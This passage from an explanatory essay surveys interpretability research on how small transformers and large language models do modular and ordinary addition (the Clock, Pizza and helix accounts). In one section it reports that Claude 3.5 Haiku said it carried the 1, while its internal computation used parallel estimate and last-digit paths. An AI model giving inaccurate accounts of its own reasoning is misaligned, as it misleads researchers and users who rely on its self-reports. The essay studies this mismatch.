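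Neurons can multiply as well, because squaring *u* + *v* produces the product 2*uv*. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed this in a network without attention that added numbers mod 23. Its neurons used the usual ReLU rule, which passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero. When the researchers made the trained network's neurons square their inputs instead, it still got every sum right. When they made the neurons pass on their inputs unchanged, accuracy fell to 4%, the same as guessing.

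### The evidence for the Clock

Nanda and colleagues began with the embedding. Any list of 113 numbers is the sum of a constant and waves of 56 frequencies, and a Fourier transform calculates how much of each wave the list contains. Untrained embeddings are random and contain all the frequencies in roughly similar amounts. The trained embedding contained only six in substantial amounts, and later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The attention patterns and the neurons' activations were also periodic. For example, the first attention head's pattern varied at frequency 35, and the first neuron's activation varied at frequency 42.

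Like a successful probe, this periodic structure is only suggestive. The output weights give more specific evidence. Together they form a table that converts the activations of 512 neurons into 113 logits. The table could in principle respond to over a hundred independent patterns in those activations, but it responds to ten (its rank is approximately 10). These correspond to a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies, and they leave out less than 0.55% of the table's size. The Clock also requires ten, because it reads off one cosine and one sine per frequency.

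If the network uses the angle identities, the activations along those ten directions should be the cosines and sines of *w*(*a* + *b*). For frequency 14, the direction that feeds the cosine contained 44.6 cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − 43.6 sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*). The identity requires coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, and these differ in size by about 2%. In each of the ten directions, a single cosine or sine of *w*(*a* + *b*) explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance.

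Most of the individual neurons also fit this account. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activity. The 44 neurons that followed frequency 14 affected the logits almost entirely through the cosine and sine of that frequency. So the network largely keeps its frequencies separate until it adds up their contributions to the logits.

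The replacement tests are the most demanding because they substitute formulas for what the network computes. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those 433 neurons with their formulas, accuracy did not change and the loss rose by only 3%. They then replaced the logits with a sum of five cosines, one per key frequency, each with a single adjustable coefficient. This sum explained 95% of the variance in the 1.4 million logits, one for every combination of *a*, *b* and *c*. The loss on the unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

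Removing parts of the computation supported the same explanation. Deleting any one of the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while deleting any of the others did not raise it. When the researchers kept only the ten directions in the MLP activations, the loss halved. When they removed only those ten, it rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

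These results would be hard to explain if the network carried the waves along without using them. The researchers also had little room for the kind of selection that helped near-random features pass an editing test, because there were only 56 frequencies to choose from and five coefficients had to account for the logits on every possible input. The explanation is still incomplete, since 79 neurons do not fit a formula well, and Nanda says the researchers didn't fully understand some details of even this model. But the evidence that this network adds by the Clock is about as strong as the evidence for any finding about a mechanism.

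Nanda and colleagues also trained networks with different primes, numbers of layers and amounts of data. Every network that generalised after training with weight decay used some version of the algorithm. The fit was less close in a run on 80% of the table, where the network used only two frequencies and the cosines explained just 64% of the variance in its logits.

Li (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, restricted most of the weights to −1 and 1, hoping the network would find a simpler procedure without trigonometry. A few key frequencies appeared again, along with more noise. Li cautions that the results do not show exactly which algorithm the network learned.

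### What happened before the jump

Once they knew the mechanism, Nanda and colleagues could look for signs of it in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They defined two progress measures. *Restricted loss* is the loss when we keep only the five key frequencies (and a constant) in the logits, so it measures how well the network would do with the Clock alone. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when we remove those five frequencies. A memorised answer should be spread over all the frequencies, so removing five of them should raise the loss only a little. The loss should rise much more if the network relies on the Clock.

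For the first 1,400 epochs, excluded loss fell along with the training loss while restricted loss stayed high. The network was memorising.

From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, training loss stayed low and test loss stayed high, so those two curves gave little sign that the network was changing. But excluded loss was rising and restricted loss had begun to fall, so even on the training pairs the network was gradually moving from memorised answers to the Clock. The weights were also getting smaller.

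The jump came between epochs 9,400 and 14,000. By then the Clock was largely in place, and weight decay was removing the memorised answers that had been interfering with it on unseen pairs. Nanda and colleagues call this last phase "cleanup". They argue that weight decay favours the Clock once it exists because it gets the same training loss as memorising with smaller weights. Consistent with this, a network trained without weight decay never made the jump, and its excluded loss never rose.

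This is probably the strongest argument that we learned something new from the mechanism, because it changed the explanation of a phenomenon that people already cared about. The jump in test accuracy, which had looked like a sudden discovery, was the end of a long and fairly smooth process. However, the measures depend on knowing the finished network's frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues say that they cannot predict when a jump will come. The measures also use only the logits, so an outsider who knew what to look for could in principle have calculated them too.

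The timing of the phases also varies. A network that He and colleagues trained on 75% of the table for *p* = 23 also memorised first and then went through two further stages. But its weights were still growing when the test loss dropped sharply, whereas the earlier network's weights had been shrinking for thousands of epochs by that point. In both accounts, weight decay removes what the Clock-like solution doesn't need. A network can also learn the algorithm without a late jump in test performance. When Nanda and colleagues trained on 60% of the table or more, the network generalised straight away and still used sines and cosines.

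### What a reader of the table would have seen

Anyone who reads the complete table can see that swapping *a* and *b* never changes the answer, and that each answer occurs exactly once in every row and every column. If the symbols are ordinary numerals, the reader will recognise addition mod 113 within a minute.

Simple counting, on the other hand, fails badly on pairs left out of training. Suppose the training data do not contain 100 + 50, whose answer is 37. We could count which answers follow 100 for other values of *b*, but 37 occurs only once in the row for 100, at the missing pair, so the count gives it a probability of zero. The one easy gain comes from pairs whose reverse, here 50 + 100, is in the training data. He and colleagues found that their network got such pairs right while it was still memorising, and failed on all the other left-out pairs.

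A mathematician who knew the modular addition table might well have thought of a circle. Power and colleagues had already seen circular arrangements when they plotted their networks' output weights, but that evidence came from inside the networks. Nanda describes the algorithm as unexpected. Later proofs that the task favours sines and cosines make the general method more predictable than it was in 2022, but they don't help predict the network's five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

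No count over the addition table could reveal which frequencies the network uses. Multiplying every number in the table for 7 by 3, wrapping round as usual, turns the entry 5 + 4 = 2 into 1 + 5 = 6, which is also correct. The same is true of every entry, so this renaming moves the entries around but leaves the table as a whole unchanged. It does change the frequencies, though, because a wave that went round once as we counted upwards now goes round three times. With 113 numbers, some multiplier turns any of the 56 frequencies into any other. A count that treats the numbers only as names, as the network has to, must therefore give the same result for frequency 14 as for frequency 15. Nanda remarks in a comment under his post that each of the 56 frequencies provides its own solution.

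The four other networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with the same design used different sets of key frequencies: 2, 9, 19 and 31 in the first; 40, 44 and 53 in the second; 31, 45, 49 and 52 in the third; and 17, 32, 42 and 51 in the fourth. Each network performed worse than guessing when its key frequencies were removed.

The random numbers a network starts with largely determine which frequencies survive training. Ding and colleagues took ten random starting embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, changing the other starting weights and the training samples every time. The stronger a frequency was in the starting embedding, the more often it survived, with a correlation of 0.85. When they made one frequency much stronger than the rest before training, it survived almost every time, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely did.

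A random sample of the table is not perfectly symmetrical, so the choice of training pairs may also have some influence. He and colleagues excluded that possibility by training on the complete table. Their network was wide enough for all 11 frequencies to appear somewhere in it, but each neuron still settled on one. This was generally a frequency that had started out strong in that neuron and whose input and output waves were already nearly aligned.

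Even together, the training data and starting weights do not determine how widely a network spreads its computation across neurons. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of networks on the same sums mod 31 from the same starting weights, and changed only how training distributed its corrections among the neurons. Both versions learned the same kind of algorithm with sines and cosines. Networks trained with the standard method used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer, while those in which every neuron received corrections of equal size used about 254. Accuracy on unseen sums was similar, at 99.8% and 97.6% respectively. But the networks that used more neurons performed better when the researchers deleted neurons at random, while those that used fewer learned subtraction about twice as fast.

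## Whether the task or the outputs could have revealed that algorithm

Once a network has learned the whole addition table, its answers do not show how it adds. A network that adds by rotating around a circle gives the same answers as one that looks up every sum.

The logits contain more information than the answers, because two networks can agree on every answer and still score the candidates differently. An outsider who sees the output probabilities can nearly recover the logits, since the logarithm of a probability is the logit minus a constant shared by all candidates on that input. A Fourier transform of the logits would pick out the five key frequencies of the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. An outsider could therefore find these frequencies, which no count over the table reveals, but would need the probability of every candidate and a reason to look for periodic patterns.

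### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues found the alternative to the Clock in transformers that added numbers mod 59. They had fixed the attention so that it always gave *a* and *b* equal weight. This attention can only average the two numbers' positions, so it can't multiply their waves as the Clock requires.

The Pizza algorithm also starts by placing the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between *a* and *b*. With *p* = 7 and *k* = 1, the pairs (1, 1), (5, 4), (0, 2) and (3, 6) all sum to 2, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each of the other sums has its own line. The lines divide the disc into slices, like a pizza, and the network must compute which slice the midpoint is in.

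The midpoint has these coordinates:

(cos(*wa*) + cos(*wb*))/2 = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)

(sin(*wa*) + sin(*wb*))/2 = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)

It therefore lies at half the angle of the sum, or directly opposite, and doubling the angle gives the position of the sum in both cases. Absolute values can do the doubling, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*, and ReLU neurons can easily produce absolute values. The score for a candidate *c* is then approximately

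|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are. For the right answer the second cosine is 1, so the score equals that factor.

| Pair | Clock's score for the answer 2 | Pizza's score for the answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (5, 4) | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| (0, 2) | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| (3, 6) | 1.00 | 0.22 |

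Both algorithms get all four sums right. But 3 and 6 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is near the centre, where all the lines meet. For this pair, the Pizza's right answer leads the next-best candidates by only 0.08, compared with 0.38 for the Clock. Other frequencies help with this pair. At *k* = 2, its factor is 0.90, although the factor for (0, 2) drops to 0.22.

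### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues compared a network with fixed attention to an ordinary transformer. In one test, which uses only the logits, they grouped the logits of the right answers by *a* − *b* and measured their variation within groups relative to their overall variation. If the difference between the inputs determines the logit, as in the Pizza algorithm, this ratio should be close to 0. It was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the ordinary one. An outsider with the full output probabilities could run a very similar test.

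Their gradient symmetry test requires access to the network's internals. It compares how a logit responds to tiny changes in the embeddings of *a* and *b*. The two responses should be alike if the network averages the embeddings, but not if it multiplies them, as the Clock does. Their similarity was 99.37% in the network with fixed attention and 33.36% in the ordinary one. Someone who can only change the prompt can't make these tiny changes, because they have to replace one whole number with another.

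In the most convincing test, Zhong and colleagues deleted all but one of the circles in the embedding and examined the resulting logits. In the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the logits' variance and the Clock formula about 75%. Accuracy fell to 32.8%, with the failures at particular values of *a* − *b*, as expected from the Pizza algorithm. With three circles, accuracy rose to 91.4%.

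Zhong and colleagues also trained networks on the same task with mixtures of fixed and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention grew, the networks switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share. Some networks ran several algorithms in parallel, and they suggest that in networks between the two types, some circles may use Clock and others Pizza. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that solved the task had embeddings close to clean circles. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

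### Logits that suggest the wrong algorithm

The logits can also suggest the wrong algorithm. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a network with fixed attention. The Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in its logits and the Pizza formula 86%, so someone who saw only the logits would reasonably have concluded that the network used the Clock. But when the researchers kept only the contribution from the absolute values inside the MLP, the Pizza formula explained 99% and the Clock formula 85%.

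The difference came from a weak extra signal. Most neurons responded mainly to one frequency but also slightly to twice that frequency. The weaker response adds a multiple of −cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)) to the score of the right answer, which helps most where the Pizza is weakest. In the example with *p* = 7, adding it with a weight of 0.4 changes the four scores from 1.00, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22 to 0.60, 0.65, 0.71 and 0.58, which are almost as even as the Clock's. The test that groups logits by *a* − *b* might still have worked, since the corrected scores depend only on that difference, but they vary so much less that noise could easily hide the pattern.

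In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock does not occur in practice. They trained 703 networks of each design and examined the two that Zhong and colleagues had published. If attention had already added the angles, the numbers entering the MLP should trace a circle. In both published networks, those numbers filled a disc, as midpoints do. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance for the frequency examined. Neither the grouping test nor gradient symmetry always separated the two designs.

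This is good evidence that the original contrast was too sharp, but not that the designs work identically. They still differed strongly in gradient symmetry on average, and some neurons in the ordinary networks partly followed a wave in *a* + *b* that attention had helped to produce. It also doesn't undermine what Nanda and colleagues found after the MLP, where both algorithms produce the cosine and sine of *w*(*a* + *b*). The dispute is about how much of the multiplication happens earlier, which can't be determined from the networks' answers.

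### How the MLP doubles an angle

Nanda et al. and Zhong et al. had described what goes into the MLP and what comes out, and had checked the description on every input. Neither group had explained how 512 neurons, each of which only replaces negative numbers with zero, turn a wave in half the angle into a wave in the whole angle.

Yip and colleagues' answer is that the MLP approximates an area under a curve by adding up rectangles. Each neuron's input is a wave with its own shift, or phase, *φ*. In the weights that connect the neuron to the logits, the phase is almost exactly 2*φ*. If there were infinitely many neurons with evenly spread phases, their combined contribution to the logit of *c* would be the integral

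∫ ReLU(cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + *φ*)) cos(*wc* + 2*φ*) d*φ* = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

taken over a full turn. The right-hand side is the Clock's score, and the Pizza's factor multiplies it from outside. A real network has a limited number of neurons per frequency, so it gets a sum of rectangles. The neuron's activation gives the height of its rectangle, and its weights give the width.

In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, this sum differed from the exact integral by 3 to 5% at each of the four key frequencies. Using the weights alone, they also proved an upper limit on the error of between 48 and 70%, which is loose but still rules out some behaviour on every possible input. Of the 151 networks they trained, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in all neurons, and in those networks the error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

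The outputs probably could not have revealed this step, since an MLP whose neurons squared their inputs could also double the angle.

### Deriving the waves from the task

*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) derives the mechanism of a simplified network from the table rather than from the trained network. A network's margin is the smallest lead that the right answer has over any wrong one, across the whole table. Larger weights can always increase the margin, so the paper compares networks whose weights have the same total size. An earlier theorem showed that as weight decay becomes very weak, the network with the lowest training objective approaches the largest possible margin.

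Morwani and colleagues proved that if such a network has a single hidden layer of at least 4(*p* − 1) neurons that square their inputs, every neuron uses a single frequency and every frequency appears in at least one neuron. Some other weights also produce a perfect table without concentrating on single frequencies, but they have a smaller margin. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the theorem to sums of more than two numbers. For four numbers mod 47, the theorem requires 2,944 neurons, and a trained network of that size used all the frequencies.

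So sines and cosines can be derived from the task, the architecture and the training objective. This is a success for the strongest form of dataset inspection. However, the theorem is about a different network, and its prediction that all frequencies appear is wrong for the transformer, which used five of 56. Morwani and colleagues were also trying to explain what Nanda and colleagues had already found.

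Andrey Gromov had written down by hand the weights for a network of this kind, also in 2023. That shows such a solution exists, but not that training will find it.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to deriving the algorithm without assuming waves from the start. Earlier work by He and colleagues explained how frequencies compete within a neuron, but it began by splitting the weights into waves. Wang and colleagues begin with the table of answers. For *p* = 7 and *a* = 1, the answers for *b* = 0, 1, 2 and so on are 1, 2, 3 and so on, wrapping round to 0. Each value of *a* shifts this list by a different amount. Waves are the natural building blocks for this table because a shifted wave is still a wave of the same frequency, while most other patterns change into something new when shifted.

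Their equations show that these shifts dominate the early changes in a network whose weights start small. Each frequency in a neuron then grows or shrinks almost independently of the others, and the neuron usually settles on the one with the best starting values. Weight decay shrinks neurons in which no frequency grows fast enough. Wang and colleagues tested this on a network for *p* = 7 by running their simplified equations from the same starting weights. About half of its 50 neurons settled on a frequency, and the equations predicted the right one for 93% of those. Guessing among the three possible frequencies would have been right a third of the time.

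They also applied the method to XOR, which compares two binary numbers and gives a 1 wherever their digits differ. For XOR, the building blocks are patterns of +1 and −1 instead of waves. The neurons that grew during training took on such patterns, so the method can predict the type of mechanism for more than one task.

But the same work also shows that whether a network learns to add depends on its design and training, not only on the addition table. Wang and colleagues trained networks on a table in which a tenth of the training labels were wrong. Without weight decay, the network memorised all the training pairs, including the wrong ones, and got almost none of the other pairs right. With a little weight decay, it got nearly all of those other pairs right. When they used tanh as the neurons' response curve instead, the network generalised badly at every setting they tried. Their equations,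 which rely on a squared term that tanh lacks, explain why.

The theory also does not usually predict the frequencies from the task. It can when the encoding of the numbers favours some waves over others. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes a network trained on numbers mod 20, encoded by a pattern that contained three waves with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the strongest wave first. When each number is encoded only as an arbitrary label, as in the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained, no frequency has this advantage. Accordingly, the key frequencies of Yip and colleagues' 151 networks were spread roughly evenly over the possible values.

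### One algorithm behind the variants

The theory leaves much open, but it may still predict a single mechanism. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the variants share one general method, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify a whole number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, each leaves a group of candidates, and only the number 10 is in both groups.

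A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, but McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do something similar with overlapping groups of numbers. A neuron tuned to one frequency is active when the answer is in a group of numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle. Neurons tuned to other frequencies are active for other groups, and adding up the neurons' outputs singles out the right answer.

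They also proved that a few frequencies should be enough. Suppose that a network adds up equal waves at *m* randomly chosen frequencies. The right answer leads every wrong one by more than a fraction *δ* of its own score, with a probability of at least *ρ*, if

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2*ρ*)) / (ln(π/*δ*) − 1),

where *n* is the number of possible answers. For *n* = 113, six frequencies give at least a 90% chance of a lead of more than a tenth. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of *n*, and the trained networks followed this trend closely. McCracken and colleagues also replaced neurons with simple formulas in networks of one to four layers, and accuracy usually stayed at 100%.

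The claim is plausible, but it is general because it leaves out detail. McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently. The task and the type of learner now predict most of the general strategy, but not whether attention or the MLP does the multiplying, or which frequencies a particular network uses. Even the small number of frequencies is only partly explained. Networks with one hidden layer and fixed input encodings use all the frequencies, while networks with trainable embeddings or more layers use a handful, and McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why.

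### Multiplication in the wrong coordinates

For multiplication, what researchers had found inside the network was corrected by using knowledge of the task. They had looked for waves in transformers that multiply mod *p* and found all the frequencies at once, which suggested a more complicated method than for addition. Nguyen (2026; not the Nguyen of the n-gram study) argued in *The Discrete-Log Clock* that they had listed the numbers in the wrong order.

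Every non-zero number mod 7 is a power of 3. Starting from 3⁰, the powers are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. To multiply 2 by 6, which are 3² and 3³, we add the exponents and get 3⁵, which is 5. This is correct because 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. The exponent of a number is called its discrete logarithm, and using it turns multiplication mod 7 into addition mod 6. In the same way, multiplication mod 113 becomes addition mod 112.

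Nguyen trained a transformer with the same design as Nanda and colleagues' to multiply mod 113. With the numbers in their usual order, the embedding contained all frequencies in similar amounts, and none of the 512 neurons followed a single frequency. When Nguyen analyzed the same weights with the numbers in order of their discrete logarithms, four frequencies stood out and 496 neurons each followed one frequency. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 when one dominates, rose from 0.07 to 0.58.

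A careful reader of the table could have predicted this because renaming the symbols turns this kind of multiplication table into an addition table, as Power and colleagues had pointed out. The task therefore gave a reason to look for such a solution, but only the weights could show that this network had learned one, and with which frequencies. Nguyen's evidence is weaker than the evidence for addition because it consists of periodic patterns, without the replacement and deletion tests that Nanda and colleagues ran. The patterns appeared in about 80% of the training runs for 113.

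## How language models add numbers, and how they say they do it

The networks in the last two sections learned only arithmetic, whereas a language model learns to add while learning to predict text. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, mentions two ways the model could add 36 and 59. It could have memorised a table of sums, or it could use the method schools teach, adding 6 and 9 to make 15, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. Both would give 95, but neither is the method the researchers found.

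### Two paths to 95

Lindsey and colleagues computed an attribution graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found several paths running in parallel. On one path, features for the rough size of the numbers led to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and then to "the sum is near 92". On another, features for the last digits led to "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", and then to "the sum ends in 5". Together these give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92, so the model gets the tens digit right without carrying.

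The researchers labelled these features using operand plots. They gave the model all 10,000 prompts of this form with numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded how active each feature was at the equals sign. Each plot is a square with the first number along one side and the second along the other. A feature that depends on the sum appears as a diagonal band, since 30 + 62 and 40 + 52 lie on the same diagonal. A feature for last digits appears as a grid of dots ten apart. The plots are firmer evidence for a label than a handful of passages, because they cover all of these prompts.

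The guess about a memorised table was partly right. The model seems to have memorised the sums of one-digit numbers, but that takes only 100 entries instead of 10,000.

Some intermediate step of this kind has to exist. A feature adds up a contribution from each of the two numbers and is active when the total is above zero. Suppose that one feature is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The sums 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so their totals can't both be zero or below, and the feature must also be active on at least one of them, even though they equal 4 and 6. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step. This argument relies only on the design of the model and the transcoder, so anyone could have made it without examining Claude's internals. It doesn't show that the intermediate step is a table of last digits.

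The Anthropic team also tested the graph by suppressing the last-digit features of each number in turn. This weakened the whole last-digit path but left the estimate "the sum is near 92" mostly intact. With "ends in 6" suppressed, the model answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. That does not rule out a carried 1, because the school method also gives 98 for 39 + 59. The independence of the size estimate is better evidence against carrying. Nor did the model always act as if both numbers ended in the remaining digit. With "ends in 9" suppressed, it answered 91, whereas treating both numbers as ending in 6 would have given 92.

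### The carried 1

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered "95". When they asked how it got that, its explanation was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for "95" in this conversation contained the same kinds of features as before, including the last-digit table and the estimate of size.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" attributes the mismatch between how the model adds and how it says it adds to the model learning the two skills differently. The model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which were written by people who do carry the 1. It learns to add through the corrections made to its weights during training, and no text specifies which internal steps to use.

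The training data therefore predicts the model's explanation very well but its computation badly. Anyone who has seen a school textbook could have guessed that the model would mention carrying, but a researcher who relied on that explanation would have got the mechanism wrong.

This is one conversation about one sum, so we can't infer from it how often such explanations are wrong. The graph is also incomplete, and the parts that nobody can interpret could in principle include a carrying step. Even then, the model's explanation would have left out the steps that the interventions showed to matter. Asking a model how it works is also about the weakest experiment one can do on its outputs, and studying its mistakes is much more informative.

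### Addition in a list of references

Lindsey and colleagues found that the "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature was active on many passages that were not arithmetic problems. One was a table of astronomical measurements, in which the feature was most active just before the minute when a measurement ended. The measurement began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted minute 45. Another was a table of business costs, in which $26,880 was followed by $35,820, about $9,000 more.

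The most surprising passages were academic references, such as "*Polymer*, 36, 837, 1995", which gives the journal's volume, page and year. Counting one volume a year from 1960, volume 36 falls in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The feature is active because 36 ends in 6 and 1959, the year before the journal's founding, ends in 9.

The attribution graph for "1995" contained five features that the researchers recognised from plain sums. They worked with two groups of features about the journal, one for journals founded around 1960 and one for journals founded in a year ending in 0. As before, one group seems to supply the rough size and the other the last digit. Suppressing the "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature changed the model's prediction. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model was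 using the feature to add.

Neither the passages nor the operand plot would have been enough alone. Someone with only the passages would have seen tables and references in which the next number often ends in 5, and might well have labelled the feature "years and measurements ending in 5". The operand plot gave the researchers a reason to look for a 6 and a 9, even though 1959 appears nowhere in the reference. But someone who had studied only "calc:" prompts would probably not have thought to test journal references. The passages suggested where to look, and the plot suggested what the feature was doing there, which the swap then confirmed.

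An outsider could have found part of this by giving the model references with invented volume numbers and checking whether the year changed to match. That would show that the model works out the year from the volume, but not that it uses the same features to do so as it uses for 36 + 59. Lindsey and colleagues do not know how the model recognises that a reference calls for addition.

The same features can also supply an intermediate result. The model completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for 4 + 5 push it towards answering 9, but when other features indicate that a multiplication remains, the 4 + 5 features also activate the features that use the 9 to get 27.

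### Waves, helices and rules of thumb

Researchers who study addition in open models describe it in terms that sound quite different. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B on the same 10,000 sums, of which the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. They found that a formula with one straight line and four circles describes a number's representation well:

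*h*(*a*) ≈ *C* · [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

*h*(*a*) is the list of activations for the number *a*, and *C* is a table of multipliers they fitted to the model. *T* is the period, the number of steps it takes to go once round a circle. A line combined with a single circle traces a helix, like a spring, so they call the whole shape a generalised helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activations with those for the right one. At the most effective layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 8.34 on average. Inserting the helix's approximation of the right activations instead raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the best general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions and 3.09 for a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers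 in shuffled order had no such effect, so the helix does not work merely because it is flexible enough to fit anything. The helix did less well than the general-purpose summary on three other tasks, including dividing by 5 and multiplying by 1.5, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the representations may contain more than a helix.

In GPT-J, a small share of the attention heads copy the helices for *a* and *b* to the last position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for *a* + *b*, and later layers turn this helix into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the Clock, the rotation algorithm from the small transformer. This evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the Pizza algorithm also ends with the cosine and sine of the sum.

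*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do arithmetic using a "bag of heuristics", simple rules applied by individual neurons, rather than a single procedure. For example, one neuron favours the answers "5", "05" and "005", and the paper classifies it as responding to results between 4 and 6.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a model scores each candidate answer by adding four waves of equal amplitude, with the periods that Kantamneni and Tegmark found. Each score then depends only on how far the candidate is from the right answer.

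| Candidate answer | Periods 2, 5 and 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Off by 1 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Off by 2 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| Off by 5 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Off by 10 | 3.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

The three short waves identify the last digit but can't distinguish answers that are ten apart. The long wave gives a rough idea of size, and a real model also has the straight line for this. Lindsey and colleagues found the same split in Claude. A neuron that tracks some of these waves will look as if it follows a rule of thumb about last digits or ranges.

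Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found direct evidence of this link in Llama 3.1-8B. They identified 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, that carry out addition. The neurons form separate clusters, each of which computes the sum for one period.

Some disagreement remains. Claude also has features for sums that begin with particular digits, and a few waves describe these features badly. It is partly a matter of taste whether several partial calculations that add up to an answer count as one algorithm or as a bag of heuristics. But if the model uses many rules that fit no common formula, the helix is only an approximation, and it should fail on the inputs where those rules matter most.

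### Errors that fall on single digits

In the table, an answer that is off by 10 scores almost as high as the right one, while an answer that is off by 1 scores much lower. A little noise should therefore make such a model err by 10 much more often than by 1.

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, had already found errors like this from outputs alone. They gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, each with a total below 1,000. Most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had just one wrong digit, and often it wasn't the last. GPT-4o made similar errors when adding twenty numbers. If the correct answer is 833, such a model is more likely to output 823 or 633 than 834.

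They also asked Llama which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in only one digit. It was wrong on 6% of pairs that differed in the units, 3% in the tens and 8% in the hundreds. A model that stored each number as a quantity should make many more errors comparing 121 with 122 than comparing 121 with 221. Levy and Geva inferred that the model represents numbers digit by digit in base 10. Llama has a single token for every number up to 999, so the pattern can't come from writing the answer one digit at a time.

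They then trained a probe on the models' activations for each digit, which places the digit on a circle of ten. The probes recovered every digit of an unseen number 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral 7B. In most other bases, accuracy did not exceed 20%, and a single circle for the whole number recovered it less than 1% of the time. They had therefore inferred the right base from the errors before they examined any activations.

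Their causal test gave weaker results. On prompts such as "375 + 0 =", they changed the model's representation of the number to shift one digit by five, which should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in only 10 to 15% of cases, although about half of its answers were close. The usual alternative, which treats the number as a point on a line, succeeded less than 1% of the time. Levy and Geva acknowledge that the model may also represent the number in other ways.

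Levy and Geva also use outputs to argue against the idea that models remember the answers to sums. Razeghi and colleagues had raised that possibility by showing that GPT-J did better with numbers that were common in its training data. But Llama 3 8B gets about half of its sums of seven two-digit numbers right, and there are around 10¹⁴ such sums, far more than any training text could contain.

These output-only experiments established that base 10 matters and that the model had not simply memorised the answers. But a model that used the school method and made occasional slips in one column would also get single digits wrong. A better experiment might distinguish that method from the two paths in Claude. A model that sometimes failed to carry would give answers ten too low, and only for sums that need a carry, whereas a model that estimated size poorly could give answers ten too high or ten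 too low, with or without a carry. If the model rarely made mistakes, one could look at which wrong answers it gave the highest probability. Even a clear result would not show that the model also uses the last-digit step to work out the years in references.

### Periods that are already in the text

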